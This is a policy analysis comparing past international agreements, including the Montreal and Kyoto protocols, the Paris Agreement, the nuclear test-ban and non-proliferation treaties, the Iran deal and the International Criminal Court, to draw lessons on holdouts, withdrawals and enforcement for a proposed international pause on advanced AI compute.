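Economists disagree about how much credit the Montreal Protocol deserves for the early cuts. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites a US government estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancers. The benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if the United States had been the only country to cut. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), found that many countries had cut their emissions before the protocol required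 it, and suggested that the treaty mostly formalized cuts governments would have made anyway. Substitutes made the cuts easier. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it had replacements to sell.

This explains why rich countries moved first, but not why China and India followed. The fund is the best-supported explanation for those two, because both had asked for money and joined within two years of getting it. The trade ban began at about the same time, so the dates alone can't rule it out. Trade is a better explanation for South Korea, which exported cars and electronics to members, joined in 1992 and did not ask the fund for help.

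Members seldom had to enforce the trade ban, because nearly everyone joined. This makes its effect hard to measure, although enforcement would also be rare if the threat worked. Lawyers still treat the clause as a model. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* recommends that negotiators of a plastics treaty consider banning all imports of plastics and plastic products from countries that don't join.

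### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol limited industrialized countries' emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012 and set no limits for developing countries. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any treaty of that kind. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it for ratification, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. American opponents objected mainly to the exemption of China and India, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

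Kyoto's entry-into-force threshold then gave Russia a veto. The protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialized countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent and Russia for 17.4 percent, so the others could reach the threshold without the United States, but without Russia as well they had only 46.5 percent. Russia won a larger credit for its forests in 2001 and European support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization in 2004. It ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia could meet its target without cutting emissions, because they had already collapsed along with the Soviet economy.

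If a pause treaty could take effect only once its members held 25 percent of the world's AI compute, and the United States refused to join, China would be in the position Russia was in with the Kyoto Protocol. The other countries hold too little compute to bring the treaty into force without China, which might ask for chips in return for joining.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised a 6 percent cut, but then let its emissions rise far above the target. In December 2011 it gave notice that it was leaving. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars in emission credits. Under Kyoto's rules, a member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, but this penalty had no effect on a country that took no part in that period. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but took no targets for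 the years after 2012.

Studies of Kyoto's effect on emissions reach different answers:

- Nada Maamoun, in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success* (2019), estimates that it lowered the emissions of countries with targets by about 7 percent.
- Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2017), compared major emitters with weighted combinations of similar countries without targets and found hardly any effect.
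- Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), also find a 7 percent fall in domestic emissions, but no fall in the emissions caused by what people in those countries consumed. The countries had imported more of their carbon-intensive goods instead.

The last result is the most relevant to a pause. If companies in member countries shut down their own AI chips and rented American ones, members would meet their obligations on paper while the same work continued elsewhere. China's carbon dioxide emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012, an increase far larger than any plausible estimate of the reductions due to Kyoto.

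### Paris and two American exits

The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted both the United States and China by requiring less of each. Every country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. President Obama held that the agreement imposed no binding obligations on the United States and so did not need the Senate's approval. Joining without that approval also made it easy for a later president to leave.

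The dates below come from 21st Century Chronicle and the two official withdrawal notices, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) and *United States of America* (2026).

| Date | American step |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2020 | First exit from the Paris Agreement takes effect |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States rejoins |
| 27 January 2025 | It gives notice of a second exit |
| 27 January 2026 | The second exit takes effect |
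| 27 February 2026 | It gives notice that it is leaving the UN climate convention |
| 27 February 2027 | Exit from the convention takes effect |

Only members of the 1992 UN climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, which was adopted under it. The US Senate approved the convention by 92 votes to 0. In January 2026, Trump announced that the United States would leave it as part of a wider withdrawal from international bodies. This was the first such announcement by any country.

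Lawyers disagree about whether the United States could easily rejoin. Oona Hathaway of Yale told Carbon Brief that a future president probably could do so on the basis of the Senate's 1992 vote. Joanna Depledge of Cambridge thinks the Senate would have to approve again, and that "there is no way back now". Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for an AI pause, said at the November 2026 climate talks that the United States would need a Democratic administration in 2029 to lead on climate again, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). A pause lasting decades would have to survive several changes of party, though one of a year or two could begin and end within one presidency.

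No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020. After the second American exit, delegates from 196 countries still came to the 2026 climate talks in Antalya, Turkey (COP31), according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. China also stayed in. Its environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said in June 2026 that the process would not slow down just because some countries stayed away, according to InfoQuest's Thai report *จีนยืนยัน ความร่วมมือแก้โลกร้อนไม่สะดุด เพียงเพราะ "บางประเทศ"* (2026). He was speaking at a meeting China hosted with the European Union and Canada.

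### What the exit did to money and pledges

The smallest gap, in the budget of the convention's secretariat, was the easiest to fill. The United States used to pay about 22 percent of the core budget. When it stopped, Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, and other donors covered the shortfall. According to Sengupta's *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?*, the secretariat has only around 450 staff.

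Nobody replaced the much larger sums for developing countries. The Trump administration cancelled $4 billion in US pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt. Total development aid fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, and the United States caused 70 percent of the decline, according to a Heinrich Böll Foundation report cited in news.at's *UNO-Klimakonferenz mit Klimafinanzierung als "Dauerbrenner"*. If that share applies to the 2025 fall, other donors' cuts alone would have lowered the total by about 7 percent. At COP31 the Adaptation Fund raised $50.2 million toward an annual target of $300 million, and Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia gave nothing, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*.

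Future commitments look worse than current spending. Climate finance for developing countries reached $137 billion in 2024, according to a Brazilian analysis cited in *Urgent climate finance pleas at COP31 face a non-urgent response* (2026). But public money promised for the next few years has dropped by about 71 percent, to $11.7 billion a year, according to Carbon Brief figures quoted by energysecurityfreedom, a blog hostile to climate policy, in *When It Comes to Climate, Follow the Money*. That drop overstates the likely fall in spending, because most old pledges expired in 2025 and several large donors have not yet announced new ones. Still, other rich countries have not replaced the United States' contributions. If a compute pause lost American funding, a philanthropist might cover the dues for an inspectorate, but probably not a fund that paid countries to stay in the pause.

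The effect on other countries' targets is harder to establish. UNEP's October 2026 report projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments keep all their promises, up from 2.3 to 2.5°C a year earlier, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). UNEP attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised figures for past emissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The direct effect of removing the American targets is small, at 0.06 to 0.07°C according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The United States had promised to cut emissions by 61 to 66 percent by 2035, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

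Other members' commitments show some signs of weakening. Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable* reports that only 60 of 193 members had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the September 2025 deadline. Climate Action Tracker concludes that the full round of targets did not meaningfully improve the outlook, and says that Canada and New Zealand are rolling back their policies. But by its account, overall progress has been stalled for five years, and for most of that time the United States was a member with an ambitious target. Most of the gap between pledged and needed cuts would exist even if Trump had not withdrawn the United States. Global pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, while the path with the least overshoot of 1.5°C requires 45 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

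Emissions from India, Russia and the European Union fell in 2025, while those from the United States, China and Indonesia rose, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The American increase was the largest in the world, at 133 million tonnes, or about 0.2 percent of the world total of 58.4 billion tonnes.

COP31 ended without an overarching agreement, the first such failure since 2009. Vasilopoulos, in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, describes a clash between governments led by the European Union, which wanted the text to mention fossil fuels, and Russia and the Arab states, which did not. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame European tactics. The United States was absent. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, had warned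 that the remaining countries might find agreement harder without a country that often brokered compromises. COP31 fits her warning, but the previous year's talks produced a deal without an American delegation, and governments at COP31 still adopted 46 narrower decisions.

The American government has done more damage by working against climate measures than by leaving the treaties. In 2025 it threatened countries with tariffs, and negotiators with the loss of visa rights, if they backed a plan to cut shipping emissions. The governments then delayed the plan. The United States made these threats as a member of the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, which it has not said it will leave. A compute pause would need protection against hostile members as well as hostile outsiders.

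### What members could deny an outsider

AI chips are easier to withhold than CFCs were. China and India could make CFCs themselves, whereas hardly anyone can make advanced chips. A coalition that includes the United States could therefore deny China more than the Montreal Protocol's members could. But denying chips to the United States would require Taiwan and South Korea to act against the country that protects them.

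The Montreal members could also offer holdouts continued trade in refrigerators, so a country that joined kept its customers. Members of a pause that halted chip production would have no new chips to sell. They could instead refuse to buy an outsider's AI services, but they would face the same problem as with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, because a finished drug or piece of software may carry no sign that an unauthorized AI designed it.

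Fossil fuels are at the other extreme, because most large economies have their own coal, oil or gas and nearly every product takes energy to make. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods. Critics of the charge at COP31 included developing countries that belong to the Paris Agreement. Penalties on chips would be narrower and would probably offend fewer governments.

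### How much one outsider can undo

A tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany does not emit does some good whatever the United States does. The climate regime can therefore continue without the United States, its second-largest emitter, because the remaining members' cuts are worth nearly as much as before. Many of those members would also want cheap clean power in any case.

A pause without the United States would lose much more, because growth in American compute would cancel everyone else's cut within months. If the United States built a superintelligence that nobody could control, the pause would have done its members little good. The ozone treaty is closer to the climate treaties than to an AI pause in this respect, because a few countries that kept using CFCs would have slowed the ozone layer's recovery without preventing it.

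Depledge thinks that an American departure from the climate treaties would have been a serious threat ten years earlier, but that the shift to clean energy is now too far along to reverse. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, a late exit is more dangerous than an early one, because the other participants have less time to respond.

### Whether there is a substitute

Cheap replacements helped make the ozone treaty work, and they are now helping to meet the climate treaties' goals, because even a government that doesn't care about the climate may buy solar panels. Since 2015, renewable power capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar power seven times as fast, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

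Today's AI could be a reasonable substitute for more powerful systems for most users, and the MIRI draft would let them keep using it. But a government that wants superintelligence for a decisive military lead would not accept today's AI as a substitute. Chip companies would also be worse off than DuPont, which could sell a replacement for CFCs. Nvidia would have nothing comparable to sell during the pause, though it might if researchers found a way to build stronger AI safely and needed new hardware to run it.

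Under the Montreal Protocol, new substitute chemicals made it easier for everyone to obey the rules. But substitution can also work against a pause, because better algorithms help a holdout get around a chip embargo.

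## Nuclear treaties that went ahead without a great power

Nuclear weapons, like an AI that nobody can control, are a danger that one country can create on its own. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 without China and France, and both eventually joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 has never taken effect, because nine countries that must ratify it either have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. Yet its monitoring network is running, and no country except North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device since 1998.

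### Twenty-two years without China and France

The NPT allows five countries to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty aims to prevent "wider dissemination of nuclear weapons", according to its preamble, reproduced on the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other countries. Those three had led the negotiations and wanted the treaty, so requiring their ratification did little to delay it.

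France refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but told the United Nations in 1968 that it would behave as if it had. It took some years to live up to that. In the mid-1970s French companies agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. South Korea dropped its purchase in 1976 and France halted the sale to Pakistan in 1978, both after American pressure.

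China did more damage. It denounced the NPT as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly, and it helped Pakistan build a bomb. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, wrote that in 1982 China supplied a bomb design and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two weapons. The Washington Post published his account in 2009, and China denies his account. Khan's network later sold nuclear technology to Libya, an NPT member, and when Libya gave up its program in 2003, it handed over bomb plans partly written in Chinese.

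France and China announced in 1991 that they would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France in June and China in August, and both joined in 1992. The Cold War had just ended, and the Gulf War had revealed how close Iraq, a member, had come to building a bomb in secret. After France's announcement, China was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty that had not agreed to join, and it was trying to recover its standing after the Tiananmen Square killings. Joining also required little of either country, because the treaty let both keep their weapons. China's help to Pakistan did not stop immediately, and in 1995 a Chinese company sold Pakistan 5,000 magnets for uranium enrichment machines.

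In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, up from six, counting Israel, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. American alliances account for part of this, because they gave countries such as West Germany and Japan a reason to do without their own bombs. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tried to account for the fact that countries with no interest in nuclear weapons are the most likely to sign, and still found that joining made a country less likely to pursue them.

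### North Korea's exit

A member can leave the NPT by giving three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council. It must explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, according to the treaty text in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1969), East Germany's law gazette. Unlike the MIRI draft, the NPT doesn't require a departing member to give up anything, and it sets no penalty for leaving.

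North Korea, the only country that has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, joined in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted, and in March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice that it would withdraw. It suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day instead of in three months, saying it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993.

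The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council within weeks, but the Council imposed no broad sanctions until October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned most of the country's exports, which fell by about 86 percent in 2018, according to South Korea's trade agency. North Korea kept its weapons, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads. In 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

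UN members are still calling on North Korea to return to the NPT. In October 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 150 to 7 for a resolution urging it to do so as soon as possible, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*. China and Russia voted against the resolution, which also covered nuclear disarmament in general. The NPT's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* notes, and so did the previous two. But no member other than North Korea has left the treaty, although Iranian politicians have threatened to.

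The Security Council took almost four years to punish North Korea, a small, poor country, after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could not punish the United States or China for leaving a compute pause, because both can veto its decisions. The pause's other members would have to agree on sanctions among themselves, and they would have much less time. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon 45 months after leaving the treaty, while a country that left a pause might catch up with the leader in AI within a year.

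### Forty-four vetoes

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These states had nuclear power or research reactors and were members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, a page from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The negotiators wanted to make sure the treaty bound every country able to build a bomb, above all India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed out of the NPT.

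India blocked the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva. It objected that there was no precedent for a rule that the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. The treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. India also wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament, so it might have refused to join under any rule, but this rule let its refusal keep the treaty from taking effect for any country.

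By August 2026, 179 states had ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force had not done so.

| State | Position on the treaty | Last known nuclear explosion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | 1992 |
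| China | Signed, not ratified | 1996 |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, revoked in 2023 | 1990, as the Soviet Union |
| Egypt and Iran | Signed, not ratified | None |
| Israel | Signed, not ratified | None confirmed |
| India | Never signed | 1998 |
| Pakistan | Never signed | 1998 |
| North Korea | Never signed | 2017 |

Such a long list would be hard to complete even if nearly every government were willing. If each of the 44 governments had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.95^44, or about 10 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be 64 percent. In reality, governments watch each other's decisions, and this has made the list harder to complete.

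President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might need to test its aging warheads. President Obama said in 2009 that he would seek Senate approval "immediately and aggressively" but did not, according to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group.

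China signed the test ban treaty on the same day as the United States and has not ratified it either, so the American refusal gives it an easy reason to wait. When Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, President Putin said he was mirroring the American position. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organization in Vienna, would like all three to ratify together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The existing members can do little except ask, as they did in a 2025 declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They regretted that the named states had made no progress for many years and urged the remaining nine to ratify.

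### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The CTBT's signatories began building its monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to take effect. They created a provisional organization in 1996, which has completed about nine-tenths of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, and other stations detect sound waves in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air. The rest sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can confirm that an explosion was nuclear.

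All signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty owe dues for its monitoring network, whether or not they have ratified the treaty. The budget is roughly $130 million a year. The United States owes the largest share, a little over a fifth, and China owes the second largest. Both have a practical reason to pay, because the network gives them data from stations on each other's territory. Russia has kept its stations running since it revoked its ratification.

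The network detected all six of North Korea's tests. In 2006, when it was little more than half built, over 20 of its seismic stations recorded the first, although its yield was below 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site. Gas doesn't always escape so quickly. After the 2013 test, the network first detected xenon 55 days later, in Japan, and after the 2009 test it found none.

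The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more anywhere in the world, according to the *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). That is about 3 percent of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. For smaller explosions, the treaty provides for short-notice inspections on the ground, which need 30 votes in a 51-member council. Neither the council nor the inspections can exist until the treaty takes effect.

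In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, its old test site. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Floyd (2026) confirmed that the test-ban treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small events in the area 12 seconds apart, but both were far too weak for the network to determine their cause.

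A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to only about five tonnes of TNT under a standard formula for explosions in hard rock. American officials said China muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities, which can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70. A muffled explosion of a few hundred tonnes would therefore be consistent with the seismic record, but a small earthquake or a mining blast might be too. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published its ambassador's denial, which relied on Floyd's statement that the network had not detected a nuclear test. Inspectors could have looked for evidence at the site if the treaty had been in force.

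### The halt in testing since October 2025

For most of the past thirty years, an informal halt on nuclear testing has served in place of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than a dozen since the treaty opened for signature, and only countries that never signed it are known to have tested in that time. The treaty may have contributed little to this decline, because governments that planned to test had a reason not to sign.

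On 30 October 2025, Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, so Trump may have meant missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. AP reported that Russia responded that it would test only if the United States did first.

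The United States hardened its position on the CTBT in late 2025. A UN committee voted 168 to 1 to support the treaty, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025). The United States cast the only vote against, explaining that it was not pursuing ratification.

Trump has not carried out the threat so far. On 30 September 2026 American scientists set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but they used chemical explosives. The test was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads. In October Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, said that no state was openly violating the ban (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

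The same month, CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories. China had raised the idea, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Visits that included test sites could help settle disputes like the one over Lop Nur. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no pledge on testing.

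Self-interest is probably the main reason the halt in testing has lasted. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so China would learn more from new tests. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes experts who expect other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up.

### How a compute pause differs

The NPT could succeed without China and France because it aimed to limit the number of nuclear powers, and those two already had the bomb. Each further country that stays without one makes the world somewhat safer, so even an imperfect treaty is worth having. A pause on superintelligence would aim to stop anyone from building it, so one outsider could defeat it. An outsider could also help other countries get the technology, as China did for Pakistan, but more easily. Khan's network took years to ship equipment to its customers, whereas anyone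 with a trained model's files can copy them in hours.

China and France took 22 years to join the NPT, far longer than Buterin's pause would last. The NPT let them keep their bombs, but a pause that let China or the United States continue building stronger AI would have no purpose. Because the NPT's cutoff was fixed at the start of 1967, no country could win the right to keep nuclear weapons by hurrying to test one. A pause that capped each member at the compute it owned on the day it joined would reward countries for buying chips before joining. A cutoff date before the negotiations began would remove that incentive, but it would probably also keep out a country that was still behind, as the NPT's cutoff did with India.

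A treaty that named only the United States and China would create 2 vetoes instead of the CTBT's 44, but they would belong to the two countries most likely to use them. Ratification thresholds based on compute have the same problem, because any high threshold gives the United States a veto without naming it. The CTBT suggests that supporters could meanwhile start the parts that need no ratification, such as a shared chip registry and an inspection staff, with every signatory contributing funds. These steps would be more limited for a compute pause than for a test ban, because seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometers away, while a training run gives off nothing that a foreign station can record. A pause would therefore depend on inspections, which the CTBT's signatories have never been able to start.

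An informal halt would also be harder to maintain for AI than for nuclear testing. The United States can refrain from nuclear testing without losing its lead, because it has the data from its earlier tests and its rivals cannot easily catch up without testing. If a country paused AI development, its lead would shrink.

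## The Iran nuclear deal and the International Criminal Court: exit followed by sanctions

A country outside an arrangement can also punish those who keep it going. The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and then penalized foreign companies for trade that the deal allowed. It never joined the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide, and in October 2026 it put the whole court under sanctions. European governments stayed in both, but many European companies did what the United States wanted.

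### What each side gave in the Iran deal

Iran reached the deal in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It had been enriching uranium, raising the share of uranium-235 above the natural 0.7 percent. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs need about 90. Iran agreed to stay below 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched material for 15 years. It also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and gave IAEA inspectors wider access. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

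In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016. The most valuable part for Iran was relief from American secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned country, company or person even when no American is involved.

Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018, objecting that its limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles. The inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits, apart from two small excesses in 2016 of heavy water, which some reactors use. By November 2018 all the American sanctions were back.

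### Why European companies left Iran

Washington could not order a French or German company to leave Iran, but it could cut the company off from American banks. The French oil company Total had a $4.8 billion gas project in Iran, and American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing. Total withdrew from the project within months. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks in November 2018. The EU's trade with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

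The United States still uses this threat. In August 2026 the Treasury proposed cutting Banque Misr UAE off from accounts at American banks as part of a new campaign against Iran, according to Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting "Operation Economic Outcast" To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026).

The EU tried to keep its companies doing business with Iran through a 1996 law called the blocking statute. It forbids Europeans to comply with the foreign sanctions listed in its annex and lets them claim damages for losses. The European Commission added the revived US sanctions on Iran to the list in June 2018, but member states have made little use of the law. *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq, acknowledges this but argues for using it.

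The penalties were too small to change a large company's choice. A company will defy American sanctions only if its expected loss, *p* × *L*, is smaller than the fine at home, where *p* is the chance that Washington punishes it and *L* is the value of its American business. Germany's maximum fine under the statute is €500,000. If a German company has American business worth €1 billion, any chance above 0.05 percent of losing it makes the expected loss larger than the fine. An Iranian bank sued Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary for cutting off the bank's phone lines. The Telekom group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The EU's top court ruled in the case in 2021 that judges must also consider whether defying Washington would cause a company disproportionate losses.

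### INSTEX

In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a company in Paris meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without using dollars or moving money into or out of Iran. If a German company sold €1 million of medicine to an Iranian hospital, and a French company bought €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian farm, INSTEX would pass the French buyer's money to the German seller. In Tehran, a partner company would pass the hospital's money to the farm.

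INSTEX could pay for European exports only up to the value of the Iranian goods that Europeans bought. Iran's main export was oil, which European refiners had stopped buying, and by 2019 the EU's imports from Iran were below €1 billion. The founders also limited INSTEX at first to food, medicine and medical equipment, which American sanctions already permitted in principle. Even so, companies and banks feared being associated with it, especially after an American official warned in May 2019 that its users could lose access to the American financial system.

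INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of medical goods in March 2020. Its owners, by then ten European countries, closed it in 2023. They blamed Iran for blocking further deals, while Iran complained that a channel excluding oil was nearly worthless.

Iran got more help from buyers that had little American business for Washington to threaten. In later years, small independent refineries in China bought most of its oil, usually at a discount.

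### Iran's steps after the American exit

Iran kept to the main limits for almost fourteen months after Trump's announcement, hoping that the Europeans would make up for the lost trade. It then broke the limits one at a time.

| Date | Iran's step | Limit in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the stockpile limit and enriched to about 4.5 percent | 300 kilograms, 3.67 percent |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, a site inside a mountain | No enrichment there for 15 years |
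| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 percent | 3.67 percent |
| February 2021 | Ended the inspectors' wider access | Wider access |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 percent | 3.67 percent |
| June 2025 | Held about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent | None above 3.67 percent |

Uranium enriched to 60 percent has already gone through about 99 percent of the enrichment work required to reach weapons grade. By the IAEA's measure, Iran's stock would have been enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In 2024 American officials had estimated that Iran would need one or two weeks to make the material for a first bomb.

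Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium stockpile. In August Britain, France and Germany started a procedure to bring back the UN sanctions lifted under the deal, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China called this illegal, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions no longer applied.

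The deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions avoided the veto in the Security Council. Once a party complained of a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. A permanent member could use its veto to restore sanctions but not to stop them. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, but most of the Council refused because the United States had left the deal. Members of a compute pause could likewise agree in advance on penalties that take effect unless a majority votes to suspend them. That would save time when a state left, but it would do nothing to make companies obey.

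### The court and its absent powers

The International Criminal Court opened in The Hague in 2002, after 60 countries had ratified its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. The treaty could take effect without any particular country, so the United States, Russia and China could not block it by staying out. The court now has 125 members, including every EU country, Japan and South Korea.

The International Criminal Court can prosecute citizens of non-members for crimes committed on a member's territory. This is the main American objection to the court, and its 2024 arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza made the objection more urgent for Washington. A pause without the United States would raise a similar dispute if members shut down American companies' data centers on their own territory.

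In February 2025 Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who help the court investigate Americans or citizens of certain allies. Duval (2026) reports in *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* that by September 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges and four other officials. The court's president, Tomoko Akane, was among them. Russia had already sanctioned her, according to Shelton (2026) in *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer*, but European banks depend far less on the Russian financial system than on the American one.

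On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury put the court itself on its sanctions list. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that Americans may no longer deal with the court without a license, and that foreigners who give it material support risk sanctions themselves. One license allows payment of salaries, rent and members' dues until 7 April 2027, and another allows software and internet services with no end date. The State Department may adjust the first license depending on the members' progress toward meeting American demands.

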